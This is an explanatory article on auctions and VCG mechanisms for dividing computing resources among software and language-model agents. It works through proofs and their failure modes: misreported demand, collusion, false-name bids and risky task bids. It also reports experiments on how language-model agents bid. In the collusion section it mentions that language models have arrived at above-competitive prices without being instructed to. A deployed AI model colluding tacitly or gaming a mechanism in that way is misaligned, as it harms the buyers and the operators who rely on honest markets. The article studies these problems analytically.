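# Auctions and VCG mechanisms for allocating resources among AI agents

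## How markets allocate resources among software agents

An auction uses bids to decide who gets a scarce resource and what they pay. Computer scientists use auctions to divide resources among software agents, which are programs that act for a user or owner and choose their own bids or actions. The agents may compete for processor time, network capacity or data, or for the right to do a task and collect the fee. The best-known design is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which sets payments so that each agent does best by reporting its true values. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) described an early market, run by hand, for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at once.

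Suppose that a few hundred agents share a cluster of machines. A central scheduler can measure the number and size of the waiting jobs, but not what each job is worth to its owner or how much the owner would lose if it ran tomorrow. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) add in *Spawn* that in a large network the relevant facts are scattered and change quickly, so no central controller can collect them all in time. According to *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper on sharing computing resources, users who set their own priorities have a strong reason always to claim the highest one, while administrators who set priorities for them spend a lot of time on it and make mistakes. Charging for priority helps because users then have to pay for exaggerated claims.

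In economics, an agent's valuation is what it would gain, in money terms, from each possible allocation. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and payments. Social welfare is the total value an allocation produces, minus the costs of producing it, and an efficient allocation maximizes social welfare.

### WALRAS and market-oriented programming

Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) proposed solving allocation problems by building an artificial economy and computing its competitive equilibrium, the prices at which supply meets demand when every agent takes the prices as given. Wellman called this market-oriented programming. The software, WALRAS, is named after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century French economist who first envisaged a system of interconnected markets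 in equilibrium.

The programmer first lists the goods and the agents. Consumer agents start with a stock of some goods and choose the best bundle they can afford at current prices. Producer agents turn some goods into others and choose the most profitable level of output. Agents share only their bids, not their preferences or technology.

WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. For one good at a time, an agent calculates how much it would buy or sell at each possible price, assuming all other prices stay fixed, and submits this schedule to the good's auction. The auction adds up the schedules, then finds and posts the price at which total demand equals total supply. The new price can make bids for other goods out of date. For example, if an agent bid for trucks when fuel was cheap and fuel then becomes expensive, the agent puts trucks back on its list of pending bids and submits a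 new schedule. The process ends when every auction clears and no agent has a bid left to revise. The auctions don't coordinate with one another, and agents need no information about each other.

The textbook ancestor of this procedure is tatonnement (French for "groping"), in which agents report only the quantity they demand at the current prices and an auctioneer adjusts all the prices together:

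$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha \, z(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of prices at step $t$, $z$ is demand minus supply for each good, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Neither method always converges, but both do under gross substitutability, which means that when the price of one good rises, demand for the other goods does not fall. Goods that agents use together violate this condition. An agent that needs memory and processor time in fixed proportions will buy less memory when processor time becomes more expensive, and prices may then keep changing without settling. When an equilibrium exists, it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse.

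Wellman tried WALRAS on a small transport problem with four locations. One shipper must move 10 units of cargo from location 1 to location 4, and a second must move 10 units from 4 to 1. Both routes pass through location 2, where each shipper can either go straight to its destination or take a detour through location 3. Both detours use the link from 2 to 3. Every link becomes congested, so each extra unit of cargo uses more of a general transport resource than the last. Moving $x$ units over the shared link uses $2x^2 + 5x$ units of that resource.

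In the first version, the only agents were the two shippers, who split the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it. Each sent 2.86 units over the common link, and the total cost was 1143, compared with a minimum possible cost of 1136. The shippers overused the common link because each paid the average cost per unit, $2x + 5$, where $x$ is the total number of units on the link, while an additional unit raised the total cost by $4x + 5$. The other shipper bore part of the difference.

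Wellman then added a carrier for each link, a producer agent that buys the transport resource and sells passage over that link. A carrier that takes prices as given maximizes its profit by supplying passage until the cost of one more unit equals the price. Shippers therefore faced the full cost of the congestion they caused. The price of the common link rose from 16.3 to 22.1, and Wellman's cost functions imply that each shipper's traffic on it fell to about 2.14 units. The total cost fell to 1136, the optimum. The market came within 10 percent of the right cargo movements after 36 bidding cycles and within 1 percent after 72. The shippers' spending rose from 1143 to 1514, but 378 of that was carriers' profit, which Wellman returned to the shippers in equal shares.

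The saving was only 7 units in 1143, and Wellman did not present the example as a breakthrough in routing. A third version of the market, in which middlemen bought passage over successive links and resold it as a single trip, behaved almost exactly like a routing algorithm Robert Gallager published in 1977. The example is interesting because a small change, giving each congested link a profit-seeking owner, turned a wasteful outcome into the best one without any part of the system needing information about the whole network.

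### What happens when agents can move prices

All of this assumes that agents act as if they cannot affect prices. That is reasonable when each agent is a small part of a large market, but an agent large enough to move the price could earn more by accounting for its influence. Wellman called the assumption a serious limitation of WALRAS.

A market can be unstable even when no agent tries to manipulate it. *A Simple Computational Market for Network Information Services* (Mullen and Wellman, 1995) describes a market in which sites on a network chose between fetching weather images over the internet and keeping a local copy. In one set-up, the market never settled. When a site switched to a local copy, network traffic and the price of bandwidth fell, so fetching the images over the internet looked cheaper. The site then switched back, the price rose again, and the cycle repeated.

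An agent that anticipates its effect on prices can profit by misreporting its demand. Suppose a buyer values a first hour of computing at 10 and a second at 7, a seller's costs are 3 for the first hour and 6 for the second, and the auction sets the lowest price that clears the market. If the buyer reports its demand honestly, it gets both hours at 6 each, paying 12 for computing it values at 17, a gain of 5. If it pretends to need only one hour, the price drops to 3 and it gains 7. The second hour then goes unsold, even though it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

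*On the Gains and Losses of Speculation in Equilibrium Markets* (Sandholm and Ygge, 1997) shows how to compute the most that an agent can gain by misreporting its demand. It also constructs false demand schedules that steer the market to the outcome where the agent collects that gain. In the market they studied, the gains shrank as the number of agents grew. *Constructing Speculative Demand Functions in Equilibrium Markets* (Sandholm and Ygge, 1999) shows that an agent with wrong beliefs about the others could lose considerably if it used a strategy meant for perfect knowledge. However, Sandholm and Ygge found it fairly easy to build schedules that gained even with large estimation errors.

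Wellman suggested splitting agents into smaller ones, letting new agents enter freely, and hiding the market's structure so that agents cannot find out how much power they have over prices. A designer who writes all the agents can also program them to take prices as given. These measures offer little assurance when the agents belong to different owners, who write their own code and seek an advantage.

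Some early systems for sharing tasks and computing time used prices, and others did not. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed the contract net for networks of cooperating processors. A node with a task announces it, idle nodes that qualify send bids, and the node that announced the task awards the contract. The bids describe capabilities and contain no prices. In Smith's example, a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, a bid gives a node's position and lists its sensors. This information is enough when all the nodes serve one purpose and have no reason to lie. Sandholm (1993) later added prices based on marginal cost, so that delivery centers belonging to two Finnish companies could trade deliveries whenever one of them could make the trip more cheaply. Spawn, built by Waldspurger and colleagues, used money from the start. It auctioned time on idle workstations to programs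 that received a steady income and divided it among their subtasks. When three programs had incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 on a simulated network of 64 machines, they obtained machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1, and on up to nine real workstations the system ran at about 90 percent of the ideal speed. Prices were less stable. In a single repeated auction among bidders with incomes of 1, 2 and 3 dollars a round, the price averaged 6 dollars but varied between 3 and 8. The experiments showed that a computer market could run and that money could work as a form of priority. Because human administrators could assign the incomes, the experiments did not test whether the time went to the most valuable jobs.

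### The second-price auction and VCG

Spawn sold each slice of time by a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which bids are secret and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour is worth 7 to an agent and the best rival bid is 5. If the agent wins, it pays 5 whatever it bid, so bidding below 7 cannot lower the price and may lose the hour. Bidding above 7 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is also above 7, and then the agent pays more than the hour is worth.

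A mechanism is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if each agent does at least as well by reporting its true valuation as by reporting anything else, whatever the others do. An agent in a truthful mechanism therefore doesn't need to model its rivals. VCG extends this property from auctions of one item to auctions of any number of items, in any combination. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) were early to propose a version of VCG, the Clarke tax, for automated agents that must agree on a joint plan. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) reported that Facebook was selling its advertisements through VCG auctions.

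The mechanism asks every agent for its valuation of each possible allocation. It picks the allocation $o^*$ with the highest total reported value, and then charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. In the form that Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, use, with slightly different symbols, agent $i$ pays

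$$p_i = \max_{o} \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(o) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(o^*)$$

where $w_j(o)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for allocation $o$. The first term is the best the others could do if $i$ were absent. The second is what they get in the allocation that the mechanism has chosen.

Suppose a data center has two identical hours to allocate on an accelerator, a chip for AI work. Agent A has a job that needs both hours, so it values the pair at 10 and a single hour at nothing. Agents B and C each need only one hour, which B values at 7 and C values at 6. Giving both hours to A produces a value of 10, while giving one each to B and C produces 13, so B and C win.

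| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Without B, the best allocation would give the hours to A, who values them at 10. With B present, the other agents get only the 6 that C receives, so B pays the difference, 4. By the same reasoning, C pays 3 for an hour it values at 6, a gain of 3.

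C cannot do better by lying. If it reports 2, B and C together offer only 9, so A wins both hours and C's gain drops from 3 to zero. If it reports 9, C still wins and pays 3, because its payment depends only on what A and B reported. B's payment falls to 1, but C doesn't benefit from that. Any report above 3 wins C the hour at a price of 3, and any report below 3 loses it. An agent that valued the hour at only 2 would be worse off reporting 9, because it would win and pay 3.

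The general argument takes only a few lines. Let $v_i$ be agent $i$'s true valuation. What the agent has left after paying is

$$v_i(o^*) - p_i = \Big[ v_i(o^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(o^*) \Big] - \max_{o} \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(o)$$

The last term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s report, so the agent can influence only the choice of $o^*$, and it does best when $o^*$ makes the bracket as large as possible. The bracket is the agent's true value plus everyone else's reported value, while the mechanism maximizes the agent's *reported* value plus everyone else's reported value. If the agent reports $v_i$, the two sums are the same, so the mechanism chooses the best allocation for the agent, and no other report can improve on it. This holds even if the other agents lie or bid at random.

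*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) notes that VCG payments make a truthful agent's interest coincide with total welfare. Under the payment rule above, an honest agent gains the amount it adds to the total. C raises the best total from 10 to 13, so C gains 3. When no agent places a negative value on any allocation, as here, an extra agent cannot lower the best total, so an honest agent is never worse off for taking part.

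The proof still holds if the mechanism replaces the last term with any other amount that agent $i$'s report cannot affect, but not if it adds a refund that depends on that report. Ephrati and Rosenschein worked through a case in which the agents divide the tax they have paid among themselves. One agent can then gain by misstating its preferences, because this raises the others' taxes and therefore its own share of the refund. When a group is only choosing a plan, the money therefore has to go to someone outside it. In the accelerator example, it goes to the data center.

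The data center collects 7 in all, although A offered 10 for the same two hours, because the mechanism aims to maximize total welfare and not necessarily revenue, as Nisan and Ronen note. Selling to A would raise revenue by 3 but reduce total welfare by 3. The data center also couldn't count on getting 10 if agents had to pay their own bids, since each agent would then have a reason to bid less than its value.

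A WALRAS-style market, with one price per hour, would earn more here than VCG. Any price between 5 and 6 leaves B and C as the buyers and brings in 10 to 12. But if the auction posts 6, C can claim a value of 5.10 and pull the price down. If an hour is really worth only 2 to C, no single price clears the market. Below 5, A asks for two hours and B for one, which is more than the data center has. Above 5, at most one hour finds a buyer. At exactly 5, A will take two hours or none, so total demand is three or one. A's job needs its two hours together, which violates gross substitutability. VCG can still allocate the hours in this case, giving both to A, which pays 9.

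In return, VCG requires much more information. A WALRAS agent sends one schedule per good at current prices, while a VCG agent has to report a value for every allocation that might matter to it. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that this means an infinite number of values if the resource is infinitely divisible. The proof also assumes that the mechanism finds the true optimum and that each agent bids once, under one name and on its own behalf.

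## Where theory says the truthfulness guarantee fails

The proof that honesty is an agent's best policy under VCG applies to one auction in isolation and takes each agent's valuation as given. Software agents often bid in a series of auctions, and they may have to estimate what an item is worth to them. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) reviews how honest bidding can stop being the best strategy in these settings, even when each auction follows the second-price rule.

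### Related auctions and uncertain values

Suppose the data center in the accelerator example sells its two hours in two successive second-price auctions. As before, A values the pair at 10 and a single hour at nothing, while B and C each want one hour, which B values at 7 and C at 6. If A wins the first hour, it will have to pay 7 to outbid B for the second, so it can bid at most 3 for the first. If B bids its true value of 7, it wins the first hour and pays 6, a gain of 1. If B bids 5, C wins the first hour. A then has no use for the second hour and C needs no more, so B gets it for nothing and gains 7.

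C can reason the same way. If B and C both bid 2 for the first hour, each hoping to get the second hour for free, A wins the first hour for 2 and the second for 7. The total value is then 10 instead of 13.

A VCG auction of both hours together avoids the problem, but only if one seller has both hours and all the buyers are present. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, repeats an example from Juda. Alice, who mixes concrete, values a ton of sand at $1,000 if she gets it before Wednesday, and Bob auctions one ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. Alice's best bid on Monday depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday. Juda and Parkes suggested dealing with this by using options, which are rights to buy later.

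An agent may also be unsure what an hour is worth to it. Suppose the hour is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10, so it is worth 7 on average. An agent that cares only about its average gain should bid 7, and the truthfulness proof still holds with averages in place of known values. A risk-averse agent, which gives up some average gain to avoid losses, should bid less. If it counts every unit of loss as two, it should bid 6, because at that price a possible gain of 4 balances a possible loss of 2. It then loses the hour to a rival that values it at 6.5, even though its own average value is 7.

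Sandholm's list also includes auctions in which an agent's value depends on what other agents know. If several agents bid for a dataset and only one of them has inspected it, a low bid from that agent suggests the dataset is worth less to the others too, but they have already sealed their own bids. An agent that knows its value may also lack the money to bid it. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum license at $85 million but could finance only $65 million, and the seller could not have detected that gap from the bidding.

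### The cost of working out a value

Working out a value can take a lot of computing. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, give the example of a delivery company that bids for an extra job. To learn what the job would cost, the company may have to plan its truck routes both with and without it, and each plan is a hard optimization problem.

Whether such work is worth doing depends on the other bids. Suppose an hour is worth either 0 or 10 to an agent, with equal chances, and the agent can pay 1 to find out which. If the price is 1, the agent gains 4 on average by buying without research and 3.5 by doing the research first. If the price is 9, it does better to stay out. Research is worthwhile only when the price is between 2 and 8. In a second-price auction the price is the best rival bid, which the agent doesn't know when it decides whether to do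 the research. It therefore has to guess what its rivals will do, which a truthful mechanism was meant to make unnecessary.

An agent may spend computing time on a rival's valuation problem before working on its own, which Larson and Sandholm call strategic deliberation. They proved that no mechanism in which agents report only valuations can meet four modest requirements at once: the mechanism does not work out valuations for the agents, no agent works on a rival's valuation, no agent misreports, and the agents' actions affect the outcome.

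*Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2011) describes single-item auctions that avoid this problem, provided that agents can research only their own values and those values are independent. The seller offers the item to one agent at a time at a fixed price, and each must accept or refuse before the seller moves on. An agent knows the price before it does any research, so it doesn't have to guess what the price will be. In the example above, it buys outright at a price of 1, does the research at 5 and refuses at 9. Every auction of this kind has a dominant strategy, and in some settings these auctions can produce every outcome that any auction can produce in dominant strategies. However, they can be inefficient. If the first agent values the item at 6 and the price is 5, it will buy, even if the next agent values the item at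 10.

In *Miscomputing Ratio*, Larson and Sandholm (2003) proposed a measure of how much agents lose when each decides for itself what to compute. The ratio is the social welfare that a controller could achieve by dictating every agent's computing, divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium when agents choose for themselves. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.) Suppose two agents can compute for free until a deadline and find that they value an item at 10 and 9. The first wins, pays 9 and gains 1. A controller who cared only about the bidders would forbid the second agent to compute, so the first would win for nothing and gain 10. The ratio is therefore 10, and it grows without limit as the two values approach each other. If the seller's income also counts, the ratio is 1 because the same agent gets the item in both cases, so the large ratios reflect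 payments from bidders to the seller rather than wasted value.

Larson and Sandholm's remedy for the bidders is a small charge for computing. With a charge of 0.5, the first agent gains by computing, whether or not the second does. The model assumes that agents know one another's algorithms, so the second agent can foresee this and doesn't compute. But the charge has to be smaller than the gap between the two values. With a charge of 2, there is another equilibrium in which only the weaker agent computes, and it wins. The remedy also leaves the seller with no revenue from the auction.

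Even a tiny cost of bidding can reduce a seller's revenue. In one of Rothkopf's examples, one bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the other's anywhere between 5 and 10. The first bidder cannot win with a value below 5, so even the smallest cost will keep it from bidding in those cases. The same bidder still wins, but the seller's average revenue drops from 4.58 to 3.33.

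The mechanism is also hard to compute. With $n$ items, agents can bid on $2^n - 1$ bundles, which is more than a million for 20 items. Choosing the best combination of bids is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Rothkopf points out that an approximate solution removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose A values two hours together at 10, B values one at 7 and C values one at 2, and the mechanism takes the shortcut of accepting the highest bid per hour first. A offers 5 per hour, so B gets the first hour and C gets the second, for a total value of 9. If A claims a value of 15, its bid is accepted first and it wins both hours. It pays 9, the total value the others would have had without it, and gains 1. The lie corrects the mechanism's mistake in this case, but A has to predict the mistake to know that lying will help.

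### Collusion

Under VCG, an agent can't gain by lying alone, but several agents can gain by coordinating their lies. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Failures of the VCG mechanism in combinatorial auctions and exchanges*, studied how much damage colluders can do. Suppose A bids 10 for two hours, while B and C value one hour each at only 3. With honest bids, A wins and pays 6. If B and C both claim 10, they win and pay nothing. VCG charges B for any reduction in the others' reported total, but that total is 10 with or without B. The same is true of C. The data center's revenue falls from 6 to zero, and social welfare falls from 10 to 6.

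B could not do this alone, because if C honestly reported 3, B would pay 7 for an hour worth 3 to it. But once each expects the other to claim 10, neither can gain by backing out, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

Rothkopf describes a similar conspiracy in a second-price auction for a single item, which two bidders value at $100 and $90. The stronger bidder promises the weaker one a bribe for bidding no more than $10, and then bids $100. If the weaker bidder breaks the deal and bids $90, it still loses the auction and forfeits the bribe. In a first-price auction, the stronger bidder would have to bid $10 to profit from the deal, and the weaker bidder could then win with $11.

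Conitzer and Sandholm also found that first-price payments prevent the kind of damage shown in their VCG examples. They derived the exact conditions under which colluders can succeed against VCG and studied how hard it is to compute whether those conditions hold. The conditions help a designer recognize a vulnerable auction, but they don't make VCG resistant to collusion. Collusive outcomes can also arise without an agreement. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), learning algorithms and later language models have arrived at prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Classical definitions of coalition-resistant mechanisms do not cover this case.

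### False names

A single agent can carry out the same attack by bidding under several names. Suppose B values a pair of hours at 9, so an honest bid would lose to A's bid of 10. B instead uses two names and bids 8 for one hour under each. The bids total 16 and beat A's. Each name pays 10 − 8 = 2, so B gets both hours for 4 and gains 5. The data center collects 4 instead of 9, and welfare falls from 10 to 9. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analyzes such bids and notes that false names are easier to arrange than ordinary collusion because a new email address is cheap.

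They also proved that no auction for bundles can both be efficient and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. Suppose A values both hours at 10, while B and C value one hour each at 9. An efficient auction gives B and C an hour each. B would still win if it claimed any value above 1, because C's 9 would bring the total above 10. The auction therefore can't charge B much more than 1, or B would understate its value, and the same limit applies to C.

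Suppose one agent values each of the two hours at 9 and faces only A. It could pose as B and C and pay about 2 in all, so to remove the incentive to use false names, the auction cannot charge it more than that under its own name. But an agent that values each hour at 2 could then claim to value each at 9 and buy both for about 2. It would gain about 2, and A, which values the two hours together at 10, would get nothing.

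Sellers can use false names too. In another of Rothkopf's examples, the two best bids are $15 and $10, and the seller invents a bid of $14, which raises the price by $4.

One defense against false names is to limit the valuations that agents may report. Yokoo and colleagues showed that VCG is safe from false-name bids if all valuations, both true and reported, satisfy gross substitutability, the condition under which the price adjustment in WALRAS converges. Identical hours meet this condition if each extra hour is worth no more to an agent than the one before. But this limit would exclude jobs like A's, which VCG can otherwise handle.

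Checking identities is another defense. A company can do this for agents on its own machines, but it is much harder in an open network that anyone may join. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) examines blockchain networks that buy computing from unknown suppliers through procurement (reverse) auctions, in which agents compete for payment to do a task. The goal is to spread the work over several suppliers. In the truthful design the paper proposes, cheaper suppliers get larger shares. Two suppliers with equal costs get half the work each, but if one registers twice, it gets two-thirds.

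Their false-name-proof alternative is essentially a Tullock contest, in which each participant's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, so splitting the same effort between two names gains nothing. However, the contest is not truthful. Suppliers have to work out their bids from what they know about one another's costs, and they can lose money. The work also costs more in total, because some of it goes to suppliers that are not the cheapest.

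### Tasks that can fail

When agents bid to do a task, the buyer cares about their chance of success as well as their price. Porter, Ronen and colleagues showed in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008) that plain VCG payments fail here, because the payment depends on the winner's reported chance of success, while the buyer's expected benefit depends on the true one.

Suppose success is worth $V = 10$ to the buyer. Agent 1 has a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of 3, and agent 2 has a 0.6 chance and a cost of 1. An agent's score is $V$ times its success probability, minus its cost, so agent 1 scores 6, agent 2 scores 5, and agent 1 should get the task. But if agent 2 claims to be certain of success, its score rises to 9 and it wins the task. Plain VCG would then pay it 10 − 6 = 4 whether or not it delivers, for a profit of 3.

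Porter and colleagues make the payment depend on the outcome. The agent with the highest reported score gets the task, and the buyer pays it

$$r = V\mu - s$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $s$ is the runner-up's score. With honest reports, agent 1 receives 10 − 5 = 5 if it succeeds and pays a fine of 5 if it fails. Its average payment is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, which leaves a profit of 1 after its cost.

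If agent 2 now wins by claiming it is certain to succeed, it receives 4 for success and pays 6 for failure. These payments cancel out on average (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4), so agent 2 loses its cost of 1. In general, the winner's average profit is its own true score minus the runner-up's reported score. An agent therefore profits from winning only when its true score is higher, just as a bidder in a second-price auction profits only when its value is above the price.

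The fines are a serious drawback. When agent 1 fails, it pays a fine of 5 on top of its cost of 3, and it has to be willing and able to bear that loss one time in ten. Porter and colleagues assume that agents care only about average profit, and they did not know how to minimize agents' risk.

The scheme can also make the buyer lose money when tasks are worth more together than separately. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing apart, and each of two agents can do only one of them, at a cost of either 0 or 2. If one agent's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, it is still efficient to hire both, so the buyer must pay the first at least 2. An agent with no costs could claim a cost of 2, so a truthful mechanism must pay it at least 2 as well. When neither agent has any costs, the buyer therefore pays at least 4 for work worth 3. The buyer can accept such losses and keep the other guarantees.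 But if one agent's failure also changes another's costs, accepting losses is not enough to keep them, and Porter and colleagues settle for the weaker guarantee that honesty is each agent's best policy if the others are honest too.

All of this requires a reliable record of whether the task succeeded. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to a market in which language model providers bid to answer queries. Providers have only noisy estimates of their chances of success, and the buyer pays based on the judgment of a grader that makes mistakes. A provider's best bid then depends on its estimated chance of passing the grader, not its chance of being right.

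Suppose the grader passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Agent 1's chance of passing is 0.95 and agent 2's is 0.8, so their scores become 6.5 and 7. Agent 2 wins with an honest bid, even though agent 1 would produce more value.

Chen and colleagues proved that bidding this adjusted score is still a dominant strategy, as long as a provider can learn nothing from rival bids about how the grader will judge its own answer. If rival bids can shift its estimate by up to $\delta$, the provider gains at most $V\delta$ by lying, or 0.5 in this example for a shift of 5 percentage points. The mechanism no longer guarantees exact efficiency, but the welfare loss has an upper limit. The buyer avoids losses on average if winners pass the grader no more often than they truly succeed, or if the runner-up's score is high enough to offset the grading errors.

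The profit guarantee for providers holds only according to their own estimates. If the grader is accurate but agent 2 sincerely and mistakenly believes that its chance of success is 0.9, it reports a score of 8, wins, and loses 1 per task on average, just as it did when it lied. A truthful mechanism can reveal what an agent believes, but it cannot ensure calibration, which means that the agent's stated chances of success match how often it succeeds.

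### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that VCG fails for language-model agents because a model's preferences may change with its prompt, so it has no single valuation to report. The thesis offers a proof that, for some assignment of prompts, an agent gains by reporting the valuation it would have had under a different prompt.

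Guo's proof does not establish that an agent can gain by lying under VCG. It calculates the gain from the lie using the agent's valuation under its actual prompt, which stays fixed throughout. The standard theorem applies to any fixed valuation, whatever its source, so the lie cannot benefit the agent under VCG. Guo gets a different answer because of a sign error, reversing the two terms of the VCG payment but still subtracting the result from the agent's value. Yokoo and colleagues write the terms in the same order but add the result.

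The error would make lying profitable even for agents with stable preferences. Suppose an agent values an hour at 2 and its rival bids 5. If the agent claims 9, Guo's formula sets its payment at 0 − 5 = −5, so it gets the hour and receives 5. Under the correct formula, it would pay 5 for an hour it values at 2, a net loss of 3.

If an owner changes an agent's prompt after the agent bids, VCG will allocate according to an outdated valuation. The dynamic pivot mechanism, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists among the main developments since 2006, handles valuations that change over time. It does not help if two wordings of the same request lead an agent to bid 7 and 4 for the same hour, because it has no way to determine which bid, if either, matches what the hour is worth to the owner.

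## Experiments on how language-model agents bid

A language-model agent reads its instructions and writes its bid as text, so it may not follow the strategy that theory recommends. Recent experiments have tested three assumptions behind truthful auctions: that agents report their values honestly when honesty is their best strategy, that they know those values, and that they do not collude. Newer models usually bid honestly in simple auctions, but they forecast their own performance poorly, and in some markets they keep prices above the competitive level.

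### Bidding the true value

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders. Each bidder's value was a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. They also ran ascending clock auctions, in which the price rises from zero in 50-cent steps. At each step an agent stays or leaves, without learning whether others have left. The last agent remaining wins and pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. If every agent stays until the price reaches its value, the result is the same as in a second-price auction with honest bids.

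The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

| Model | Date | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, and because the size of the error differed between models, an item can go to an agent that doesn't value it most. With these average errors, a Gemma agent that values an item at 30 would bid 24.7 and lose to a Claude agent that values it at 27. The averages also understate some errors. Claude's high and low bids partly cancelled out, but its typical bid was still off by about 2.

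The clock is easier because an agent can see that honest play is safe without thinking about its rivals. Suppose it values an item at 7 and the clock stands at 5. Leaving now gains it nothing, while planning to leave at 7 gains it nothing at worst and may win the item at a profit. With sealed bids, a bid of 7 may gain nothing and a bid of 6 may win the item for 1, so the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids to see that 7 is never worse. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

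The agents wrote a short plan before each bid, most commonly to bid just under their value to keep a profit. This bid shading makes sense in a first-price auction, but GPT-4o planned it about as often in second-price auctions (68 percent) as in first-price auctions (66 percent). Its bids averaged 82 percent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in second-price auctions.

Better explanations also helped. Telling agents that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the average size of the error from 3.20 to 1.95. Setting out the possible outcomes reduced it to 1.29. Neither improvement is quite statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues correct for the twenty prompts they tried. Asking agents to predict their rivals' behavior, which a truthful mechanism makes unnecessary, raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93.

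In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested four more capable models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (both August 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), and found that their sealed bids were on average only 0.03 away from their values. But when the researchers reworded the payment rule without changing the rule itself, describing the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 0.12 to 2.24, while the GPT-5 models kept bidding their true values. A designer would therefore need to test agents with the exact wording they will see.

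Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) compared five models with people in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They measured the average gap between actual and theoretical bids as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. GPT-5-mini was off by 0.20 percent in second-price auctions and by 0.08 percent in first-price auctions, where it had to calculate how far below its value to bid. GPT-4o was off by 8.69 and 27.55 percent, compared with 5.65 and 24.76 percent for people, whose bids the researchers reconstructed from published experiments. Llama-3-8B (April 2024) was off by 54.89 and 38.16 percent. People who erred in second-price auctions mostly bid too high, while GPT-4o mostly bid too low. In clock auctions, GPT-5-mini output the best strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so there were no bids to compare.

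*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a small VCG test with a single item. Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) bid its exact value in 30 of 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) did so in 1 of 30. The item still went to the right bidder every time.

Agents can do worse when the best bid takes more work to find. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both February 2026) as sellers that set prices for many customers over repeated rounds. By round 40 of one run, one of the models was actively setting prices for only 8 of 24 customers. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) asked small reasoning models to choose from a menu of bids. They sometimes failed to choose the best bid even when they had ranked it first in their own working, and their wrong choices tended toward the highest bid on the menu. Arithmetic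 errors explained at most 5 percent of the loss for five of the six models.

### Forecasting success and cost

In the auctions above, the researchers told each agent what the item was worth, but an agent that bids for real work has to estimate its own chance of success and costs. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast both for 93 software tasks, then compared the forecasts with actual runs. Each task required fixing a reported problem in an open-source project.

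| Model | Released | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
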